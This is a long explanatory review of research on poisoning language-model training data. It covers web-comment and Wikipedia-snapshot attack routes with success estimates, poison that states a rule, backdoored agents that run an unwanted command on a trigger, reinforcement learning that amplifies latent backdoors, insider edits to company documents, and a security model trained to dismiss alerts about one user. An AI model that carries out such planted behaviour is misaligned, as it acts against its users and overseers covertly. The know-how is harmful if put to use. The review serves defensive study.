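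A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when writing oven software. Models generally kept plausible false beliefs even when another model argued against them over several turns. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were much more fragile. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. A large amount of true text thus seems to protect well-known facts better than obscure ones. However, 40,000 documents on one fact is far more than most attackers could expect to place in a fine-tuning set.

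### From a web comment to a training corpus

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the poison straight into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, instead estimated how much of the text an attacker posted in public comment sections would reach the training data. They took pages from a late 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive supplies most of the text in many open training corpora. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with poison averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the same kind of processing that produced Dolma 3, an open corpus.

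The table follows a million randomly chosen pages through the process.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
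| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the extracted comments. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages to get 250 poison documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments. But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to try more than 800,000 random pages.

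The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters, which would stop many of the comments before a crawler arrived, so the true success rate on live websites could be much lower than 0.13%. Graf and colleagues posted comments automatically to WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, but they used their own test copy, which was set to allow anonymous posts.

The target of 250 documents is also questionable. It comes from the gibberish backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues. These comments are about 50 tokens long, and the poison documents in those experiments were more than 30 times as long. The 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, or 3% of the amount in the experiments. If the number of tokens matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to try more than six million random pages. The hypothesis about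 gradient steps suggests that the number of documents matters more, but the experiments with 250 documents did not test texts this short.

The filters were only slightly more likely to remove pages with planted comments than pages with natural ones. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with natural comments. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, and a short comment barely changes the page. This is probably also why using an AI system to repeatedly revise the comments to get them past the filters made no significant difference.

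An attacker could buy advertisements on thousands of websites without adding a single poison document to a corpus built from Common Crawl's saved pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in those pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, and at that point 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but 75.9% of them displayed the advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

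### What rewriting removes and what it keeps

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poisoning, Graf and colleagues planted the four attacks of Zhang and colleagues in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What they looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
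|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier instructions after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Preference for one brand | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly everything that depended on exact strings, because the paraphrasing model dropped odd characters and meaningless words. The harmful answers mostly survived, but without the trigger they could no longer create a backdoor. A faithful paraphrase also keeps the meaning of a claim written in ordinary language.

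If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker promoting a brand would have to try about 290,000 random pages instead of 190,000 to place 250 documents. An attacker would need to try about 2.8 million pages for harmful answers with an intact trigger, and about 16 million for the gibberish attack. Rewriting therefore protects best against the gibberish attack, which needed few documents in the pretraining experiments, and rather little against false claims and brand preferences.

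### Brand preferences in models of five sizes

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments would change a model trained on them. They chose three pairs of competitors: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time before fine-tuning.

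They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the compute-optimal amount, then fine-tuned each one on clean conversations and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size. The three poison shares are measured in tokens.

| Model | Before: 0.001% | Before: 0.01% | Before: 0.1% | After: 0.001% | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
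|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised the score by about 20 points at every model size. At 0.001%, the effect was nearly four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. But the biggest model was also trained on more poison, about 520,000 tokens compared with about 26,000 for the smallest.

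The results can therefore be regrouped to compare models trained on similar amounts of poison in corpora of different sizes. In each row below, the larger corpus is about 9 to 11 times the size of the smaller one.

| Poison tokens | Smaller corpus | Effect | Larger corpus | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 2.6 billion tokens | 9.5 | 28 billion tokens | 11.1 |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 6 billion tokens | 16.0 | 52 billion tokens | 11.2 |
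| about 2.7 million | 2.6 billion tokens | 18.6 | 28 billion tokens | 17.6 |
| 5.2 to 6 million | 6 billion tokens | 20.1 | 52 billion tokens | 18.7 |

The first two rows are more informative than the last two, where the effect had already levelled off near 20 points. Within the 65-million-parameter model, cutting the poison's share of the training data tenfold lowered the effect from 9.5 to 3.0 points. If the share alone determined the effect, the 709-million-parameter model in the first row should have shown a similar drop, but its effect was 11.1 points. In the second row, the effect weakened somewhat, but much less than the fall from 16.0 to 4.7 points within the 150-million-parameter model. The amount of poison thus predicts the effect better than its share does, even without a trigger.

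Competing text could still hinder the attacker. Few web pages directly compare Citroen with Renault, so the larger corpora may have added hardly any competing documents. The larger corpora were also used to train larger models, which may learn more from the same poison, as in the pretraining runs with 250 documents. Each pair of competitors had only 20 test questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

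The poison was also very repetitive. At about 50 tokens per example, poisoning 0.1% of the largest corpus took roughly a million examples, so each of the 40 texts appeared about 26,000 times. At 0.001% of the smallest corpus, each appeared about 13 times.

Most of the poison began with labels for the user and the assistant, so a developer could easily search for it and remove it. Two less conspicuous versions, one labelled only with "Q" and "A" and the other unlabelled, worked about as well before fine-tuning. At a poison share of 0.1%, the unlabelled version raised the largest model's score by 18.2 points.

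Fine-tuning on clean data removed much of the preference, especially in larger models. At a poison share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The unlabelled version left no measurable preference in the largest model. Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether larger models retain more or less of the effects of poisoning.

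### How a growing corpus changes the poison count

On the open web, the poison count depends partly on how the developer builds the corpus:

poison count ≈ pages planted × share crawled × share that passes the filters × copies of each page

A developer who wants more text can crawl more of the web, relax the filters or repeat good sources, and each of these can raise the poison count. If attackers' comments are spread evenly over the web, crawling ten times as many pages collects ten times as many comments. The poison share stays the same, so the larger size of the corpus gives no protection. If the attacker controls only a few websites, wider crawling stops adding poison once the crawler has found them all.

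An attacker could plant false claims in training data by editing Wikipedia articles just before they are copied. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues pointed out that developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. The program that made the snapshots went through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Editors might undo a malicious change soon afterwards, but the snapshot would keep it permanently. From past editing records, the researchers calculated that up to 6.5% of English articles were open to this attack, though account bans and limits on the rate of editing would probably have kept a real attacker well below that figure.

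Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, a 2018 language model, and 1.5% of the Pile. Graf and colleagues report that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so poisoning 6.5% of those articles would affect about 0.004% of that corpus. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for another dataset was much higher, at 0.27%, so the risk depends on how much of a corpus comes from Wikipedia. As corpora grew, most of the added text came from the wider web, where an attacker can leave comments on pages that no volunteer editors monitor.

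Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change what later users download from it. The researchers bought some of these domains, recorded the traffic, and counted over 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The resulting model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

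After the problem was reported, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. The most popular download program can now check them, but three large datasets released later still had no hashes. Checking hashes also rejects usable images. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would reject the other 1.8 million, mostly because of harmless changes such as resizing.

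In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. Since then, investigators have found what looks like a large attempt to influence training data by publishing text in bulk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The investigators concluded that its main purpose was apparently to flood language models' training data rather than to reach human readers. TildeOpen's developers responded by filtering Russian-language text by topic.

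Text that stays online can also enter a corpus more than once. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl's archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion every month. FineWeb, a large open corpus built from these crawls, is deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls, so the same page can appear many times.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how often state media articles are repeated in web training data in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted 118 million articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, but only 58 million were distinct, so each appeared about twice on average. If planted pages recurred at the same rate, 125 of them would supply 250 poison documents. Developers who deliberately repeat a source they trust would also repeat any poison in it.

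The same data show that competing text can shrink while a corpus grows. State media fell from 0.36% of FineWeb's English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but within state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. The later part of that rise happened mainly because many independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers, while most controlled outlets did not. Li and colleagues applied the control ratings for 2025 to every year, but the ratings for 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Private newspapers and other websites also compete with state media, so these figures overstate how one-sided the corpus has become.

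Languages with little text online have the least protection. State media make up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in the multilingual corpus, because there is so much other Chinese text, but they account for 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. Carlini and colleagues found a similar weakness in Wikipedia, where 22 of the 35 non-English editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one. An attacker could have altered about a quarter of the articles in the most exposed edition.

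## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

An attacker who poisons a pretraining corpus usually needs the planted behaviour to survive fine-tuning and later stages, which use far less data than pretraining but directly shape how the model answers. Mixing clean data with the poison has little effect on most backdoors, but training on clean data afterwards can weaken them.

Later training weakens planted behaviour by widely varying amounts. Some backdoors survived three stages of clean training almost unchanged, while others nearly disappeared after a couple of thousand examples. Much seems to depend on whether the later training teaches a different response in the same situation, as competing documents do within a single corpus. The size of the pretraining corpus may also matter, but very few studies have varied it when testing whether planted behaviour survives.

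### An agent that runs an unwanted command

Hu and colleagues carried out the most complete test, using the agents they had poisoned to run an unwanted command. The training after pretraining had three stages, all of them clean. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 144,000 example answers, nearly half of them about command-line work. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from 9,369 pairs of answers to favour the safer answer in each. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempted 200 command-line tasks many times, and training made the more successful kinds of attempt more likely.

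The table shows the results after each stage at a poison share of 0.1% for the ordinary-text trigger. This trigger is a kind of file path that could come up in normal work. Success again means at least one of 32 attempts contained the command, except in the last column, which gives the share of single attempts that contained it. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts at the end |
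|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The backdoor's success rate rose during fine-tuning, although the clean examples did not teach the models the backdoor. Hu and colleagues explain that a model fresh from pretraining doesn't yet know the conversation format used in the test. Once it has learned the format, its answers can show what it picked up from the poison. The two later stages changed the rates very little.

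Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who can wait while many users encounter the trigger. A single attempt was much less likely to produce the command, especially with the smallest model. Results also varied widely by chance, with final success ranging from 0.5% to 30.6% across the smallest model's three runs and from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model, so the two ranges overlap. The largest model's runs all fell between 87.9% and 96.7%.

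Models trained without poison never produced the command. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent, and they did ordinary command-line work about as well as clean models. The planted behaviour also generalised beyond the file paths in the poison documents. After fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% on paths that appeared in no poison document and 92.2% on paths that did.

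A rare string was a much less effective trigger. At the same poison share, its final success rate was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, from the smallest model to the largest. But the rare string's test was harder. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where a command like the planted one would not look out of place. The rare string appeared next to unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that might prompt such a command.

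### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Those results all come from poison that stated the planted rule as a fact. Each document was ordinary prose that mentioned that the trigger calls for the command, as if describing how a system normally works. Hu and colleagues compared this with the older method of demonstrating the behaviour, in which each document is a sample conversation where the assistant responds to the trigger with the command.

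Poison that stated the rule worked far better than poison that demonstrated the behaviour. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's final success rates were 92.7% and 3.2% respectively. With the rare string, they were 10.5% and 0.0%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations can easily overwrite because they teach other responses in similar exchanges. A stated rule is more like knowledge. Fine-tuning teaches the agent how to use commands but never contradicts the false rule, so the rule can still affect what the agent does. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with false facts fit this explanation, since a model trained on documents that gave the wrong oven temperature later used that temperature when writing software.

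The comparison doesn't prove the explanation, because the two kinds of poison differed in other ways. The conversations used chat formats from other models, none of which matched the final agent's, while the prose documents didn't depend on any format and came in a wider range of styles. Behaviour planted through demonstrations can also survive if it is simple enough. Zhang and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with sample conversations in unfamiliar formats, and after fine-tuning and DPO the poisoned models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger.

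### Success at lower poison shares

Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model with lower shares of poison, one model at each share, using the rare string and poison that stated the rule. The number of documents in the first row is estimated from the other runs.

| Poison share | Poison documents | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

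The first row probably overstates the drop, because 20.0% was the highest of three results at that share and the average was 10.5%. The other two rows represent 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, and Hu and colleagues attribute the apparent rise to chance. But neither model produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a small backdoor effect had survived.

All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus mattered. The runs with 250 poisoned documents, which had no detectable effect on the final agents, can't show this either, because corpus size and model size changed together.

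### When clean training removes a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues showed that pretraining poison survives fine-tuning and DPO. Hu and colleagues incorrectly credit Souly and colleagues with showing this too. Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether poison survives realistic post-training, and Anthropic lists designing attacks that resist post-training among the challenges attackers still face.

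Souly and colleagues' smaller tests suggest that backdoors can fade. In one, they trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five batches of entirely poisoned data, then on clean text for about 1,000 steps. The backdoor weakened roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so steps 100 to 1,000 weakened it about as much as steps 10 to 100. The model also stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

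They also compared three models that had learned the backdoor from different mixtures of poison and clean text. All three began with success rates close to 100%, but the backdoors faded at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The success rate at the end of poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

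The size of the corpus could still have some influence if planted behaviour fades during training on clean text, because a larger corpus puts more clean text between a fixed number of poison documents. If 250 poison documents are scattered at random through *n* tokens, the average stretch of clean text between one and the next is about *n*/251 tokens.

| Corpus | Average clean stretch | In batches of Pythia's size |
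|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 48 million tokens | 23 |
| 260 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 490 |
| 36 trillion tokens | 143 billion tokens | 68,000 |

In the first two rows, which match the smallest and largest compute-optimal corpora in the pretraining experiments, a slowly fading backdoor would lose little before the next poison document arrived. In the third row, the gaps between poison documents are many times longer than any of the fading experiments. A model might forget much of what it had learned from one poison document before it was trained on the next, and the attacker would then need more of them. Or the backdoor may fade too slowly for this to matter. The experiments were too short to show which would happen.

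Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored Llama model on 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, regardless of how many poison examples the model had seen.

The researchers also tried training directly against the planted behaviour. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the Pythia models with the German backdoor on 2,000 German questions with English answers. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, whether or not they first trained the model to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poison examples, about 100 of these corrective examples cut the rate below 30% but did not fully remove the backdoor. The test favoured the defender because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct.

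### Why some backdoors last longer than others

Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern. At a poison share of 0.1%, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and DPO. Two made models produce gibberish or repeat the user's earlier text after a trigger, and the third made them give false or biased comparisons. The gibberish attack survived even at 0.001%. The fourth attack, meant to make models answer harmful requests, did not survive. The post-training included many examples of safe responses to harmful requests, but presumably nothing that dealt with gibberish or repeated text.

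Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models answer harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of their 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for the backdoor to succeed more than 90% of the time. Further training on clean data with either DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning guided by a model of human preferences, reduced the success rate to near zero in all four models, which had between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters.

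Hu and colleagues took their DPO data from the same public collection of human preferences, yet DPO barely affected their agents' unwanted command. This is probably because the collection teaches models to avoid harmful answers, which is the opposite of what Sanderson and colleagues planted but has little to do with computer commands. The studies also differed in when they added the poison and how long the later training lasted, so the preference data may not fully explain the different results.

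A near-zero success rate may also be falsely reassuring. Sanderson and colleagues found that the backdoor could become active again if someone had also poisoned the preference data. With PPO, neither set of poisoned data had much effect alone, but the two together made the attack succeed. Testing each training stage separately can therefore miss an attack that spans two of them. These runs don't prove that a hidden trace survives clean training, because the later training was poisoned too.

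Later training can also weaken a backdoor without targeting it, as the harmless examples did in Llama. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers start from somebody else's model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. At the start, the researchers' software-engineering agents ran an unwanted command in 100% of triggered tests. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning on similar tasks, the rate fell to 8% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion. More clean fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the rate further, but not to zero.

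The best-known evidence that backdoors survive later training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a version of Anthropic's Claude to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour, which then persisted through standard safety training. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective removal method they tried. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data. The study is therefore good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but it doesn't show that a few documents in a pretraining corpus could create one that strong.

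### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning had little effect on the unwanted commands. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, one success rate fell from 8% to 7%, one stayed at 20%, and one rose from 7% to 8%. These changes are negligible, since each model was tested on only 100 cases. When the trigger was placed as early in the task as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning, but they could not explain the rise or say whether it would happen again.

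The effect can be much larger if the planted behaviour helps the model score well. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach models to pass questions to an outside service that usually returned the right answer. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. Reinforcement learning on clean data then raised the rate on the training questions to nearly 100% for Qwen3-8B, an open model, and to about 98% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the rates were about 20% and 13%.

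A simple calculation shows why the change can be so abrupt. In this type of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose the planted behaviour appears in a share *p* of answers and earns an extra reward *d*. It raises the average by *p* × *d*, so answers that contain it beat the average by (1 − *p*) × *d*. Since they make up a share *p* of all answers, the total push towards the behaviour is roughly

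*p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*

When *p* is close to zero, the behaviour hardly ever appears, so training barely reinforces it. The reinforcement grows as the behaviour becomes more common, then weakens once nearly every answer contains it. Qwen3-8B followed this pattern. The behaviour's rate on the training questions stayed at zero for the first 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300.

The formula also suggests why reinforcement learning did not change the other agents' backdoors. Their clean training tasks presumably never contained the trigger, so *p* was practically zero and the unwanted command earned neither reward nor penalty. The formula would also explain why Lai and colleagues failed to strengthen a backdoor they had planted with a lower share of poison, since training cannot reward a behaviour that never appears.

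In this case, the number of poison examples would matter mainly at the start, because the attacker needs only enough to make the behaviour appear occasionally. But the attack also depends on the outside service staying available and on the model having internet access during training.

### Do larger models keep more of what was planted?

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models keep more of a planted association through post-training. If they are right, the risk would grow with model size, even if each new generation of models also trained on a larger corpus. Evidence from other studies is mixed.

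| Study | Planted behaviour | Parameters | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Unwanted command after a trigger | 0.6 to 4 billion | Higher success in larger models |
| Graf and colleagues | Brand preference without a trigger | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Larger models kept a smaller part of the effect |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four different attacks | 0.6 to 7 billion | Larger models repeated more text; no clear pattern for the other attacks |
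| Zhan and colleagues | Unwanted command after a trigger | 3 to 30 billion | No steady trend |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | 1.7 to 8 billion | Near zero at every size |

Souly and colleagues also report that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted more in larger models. The largest model in the study by Zhan and colleagues is weak evidence for or against this pattern, because planting the backdoor badly damaged it. It solved 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% for the original model, so a developer who ran that test would probably have noticed the damage.

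Hu and colleagues disagree with Graf and colleagues partly because the two groups measured different things. Graf and colleagues measured the brand preference before and after fine-tuning, so their results separate what a model learned from what it later lost. At a poison share of 0.001%, their largest model kept about a fifth of the original effect, while the smallest kept about three-fifths. But the largest ended with a slightly stronger preference, 2.3 percentage points against 1.8, because it had initially learned a much stronger one.

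Hu and colleagues could not make the same comparison, because their models had not learned the conversation format before fine-tuning. Most of the difference in success rate between model sizes already existed when fine-tuning ended. After that, the two smaller models kept more than 90% of their success rate and the largest kept all of it. The results are therefore compatible with larger models simply learning more from the poison during pretraining.

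The amount of clean text per parameter also differed. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their models on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40 for every model. The biography experiments suggest that a small model may not store rare facts that a larger one would learn from the same corpus.

At a poison share of 0.1%, however, Graf and colleagues' largest model ended with a weaker preference than the smallest, although the two had started with about the same effect, so measurement doesn't explain the conflict. The missing trigger is a plausible reason. Without one, clean conversations can correct the preference, and a larger model may learn more from them, just as it learns more from poison. Testing this would require planting the same behaviour with and without a trigger in models of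 several sizes, which none of these studies did.

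## A company model trained on documents employees can edit

A company that fine-tunes a language model on its own documents usually starts from a finished model, so there may be no later training to weaken behaviour learned from poisoned documents. An employee might need to alter only a few pages. In the fine-tuning experiments, several simple behaviours took fewer than 100 poison examples to teach, and a company that turns each page into several training examples could produce that many from 20 or 30 edited pages. Thousands of other pages would offer little protection unless they covered the same subject.

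Nobody seems to have tested this by editing a real company's documents and training a model on them. The nearest experiments used artificial training examples, so any estimate for a company is partly inference. Instead of training a model on their documents, many companies let it look them up when someone asks a question. A single false page can then change an answer, but deleting the page normally ends the effect.

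### Who can change the text

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on fine-tuning attacks most often assumes the attacker can alter the training data but not the model. Anyone who can edit a company's wiki is in roughly that position, although software may rewrite the pages before the model trains on them.

At many companies, most of the staff and some contractors can edit the documents the model is trained on. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances, ideology and work for foreign adversaries as reasons insiders might sabotage a model. It covers companies that develop AI and notes that even the leading ones admit they can't yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders. An ordinary company is a less attractive target but probably has weaker defences.

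An outsider could make the same edits through a stolen account. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) describes how hackers tricked Twitter employees with targeted phishing messages in 2020 and took control of 130 prominent accounts. The hackers wanted to run a bitcoin scam, but someone who stole an account with editing rights could also alter training documents, and the edit history would attribute the changes to the account's owner.

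Software agents can also write to internal documents. In *ConfusedPilot*, a study of AI assistants inside companies, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out that these assistants need permission to write as well as read to automate office work. This creates what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. An employee who can't edit the finance pages might influence an agent that can. An agent could also spread an error without any attacker, for example by reading a false statement on one page and repeating it in ten summaries.

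### Sabotage by employees

Some employees have a motive to spoil these documents, because companies use the documents to automate employees' jobs. A gaming and media company in China's Shandong province trained an AI stand-in on a former employee's chat logs, work documents and decision-making habits, according to Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026).

A later Caixin article (2026) describes a free tool that helps workers resist. It "washes" documents before workers hand them over, replacing useful insights with statements that are correct but useless, while the worker keeps the original. Futurism reports that Koki Xu, an AI product manager who made a similar tool, said the aim was to make something that "pushes back".

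Washing a document doesn't teach the model anything false, so it isn't quite poisoning, and Caixin does not report that it has damaged any model. But it could help a poisoner, because it leaves fewer correct documents to counter a false one on the same procedure.

*Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey by Writer, which sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. The survey found that a significant share of employees were trying to sabotage their company's AI projects. The examples include refusing to use AI tools and tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective, neither of which involves altering training documents.

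The best-known case of an insider sabotaging AI training did not involve documents either. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later confirmed to the press that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training, as Fortune (2024) reports. The company then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* describes an internal notice that accused the intern of tampering with code out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared resources. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

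If the accusation is true, the intern disrupted the training process and wasted computing time. A poisoner would instead let training run normally but change what the model learns. The size of the training corpus doesn't affect the kind of sabotage the intern is accused of, so the case is evidence that insiders may interfere with training, but not that a few false documents would be enough to poison a model.

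There are no known public cases of someone changing a company's model by poisoning its internal documents. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company might mistake the effect for an ordinary model error, and would have little reason to publish the cause if it discovered it.

### How internal documents differ from web pages

An employee's edits are far more likely to reach the training data than comments on public websites. Graf and colleagues estimated that placing 250 poison documents through web comments would take roughly 190,000 attempts. If a company trains on its whole wiki, an employee who poisons 30 pages gets all 30 into the data.

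The employee can also replace a correct statement with a false one. Each such edit adds one poison document and removes one competing document. Someone who posts comments on the web can usually only add text.

A company usually has few documents that cover the same internal procedure. The web may hold thousands of pages on how vaccines work, but a company may have a single page on how to approve a refund. Pretraining can help a model recognise a false law of gravity, but it can't help with a false refund limit, because the original model has never seen the company's rules.

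Internal pages have known authors, which deters some people from making bad edits and makes those edits easier to trace. Companies also tend to trust these pages more than outside sources. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) that the risks are particularly high with external data. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that the sellers of workplace assistants focused more on outside attackers than on insiders.

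### Honest errors and outdated pages

A false page affects training the same way whether someone wrote it as an attack or by mistake. Some definitions of poisoning therefore include accidents, but daily.dev's *Poisoned truth* distinguishes deliberate poisoning from accidental pollution by stale, conflicting or poor-quality internal data.

Random mistakes are probably less harmful than deliberate poison because they are rarely consistent with one another. Krestnikov found that scattered errors influence a model less than consistent ones.

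Outdated pages resemble deliberate poison because they repeat the same wrong answer. Suppose a company lowers its refund limit and writes a new page, but six older pages still give the old limit. Six of the seven relevant pages (86%) are now wrong, without any attacker. Ordinary fine-tuning shuffles its examples and gives newer pages no extra weight, so the model would probably learn the old limit unless the training examples included dates or someone removed the old pages.

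A deliberate poisoner can still do things that rarely happen by accident, such as choosing a subject with no competing pages or repeating the same claim in varied wording.

### A model that dismissed alerts about one user

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested poisoning in a typical workplace task, deciding which security alerts deserve attention. In their scenario, a team that protects critical infrastructure receives far more alerts than it can investigate. The team adopts a fine-tuned model from outside because it scores well on a benchmark, not knowing that the model's maker trained it to dismiss alerts about a user called Alice.

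The researchers created 1,000 artificial alerts, of which 850 were benign and 150 malicious. Each gave a user's name and a short description of a suspicious program. To poison the data, they added 100 malicious alerts about Alice labeled "benign". These made up about 9% of the 1,100 alerts, but 40% of the alerts that were actually malicious. The researchers held back a tenth of the alerts for testing and fine-tuned two open models on the rest, then tested the models on 100 more malicious alerts about Alice.

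| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the general test | Malicious alerts about Alice dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | none | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
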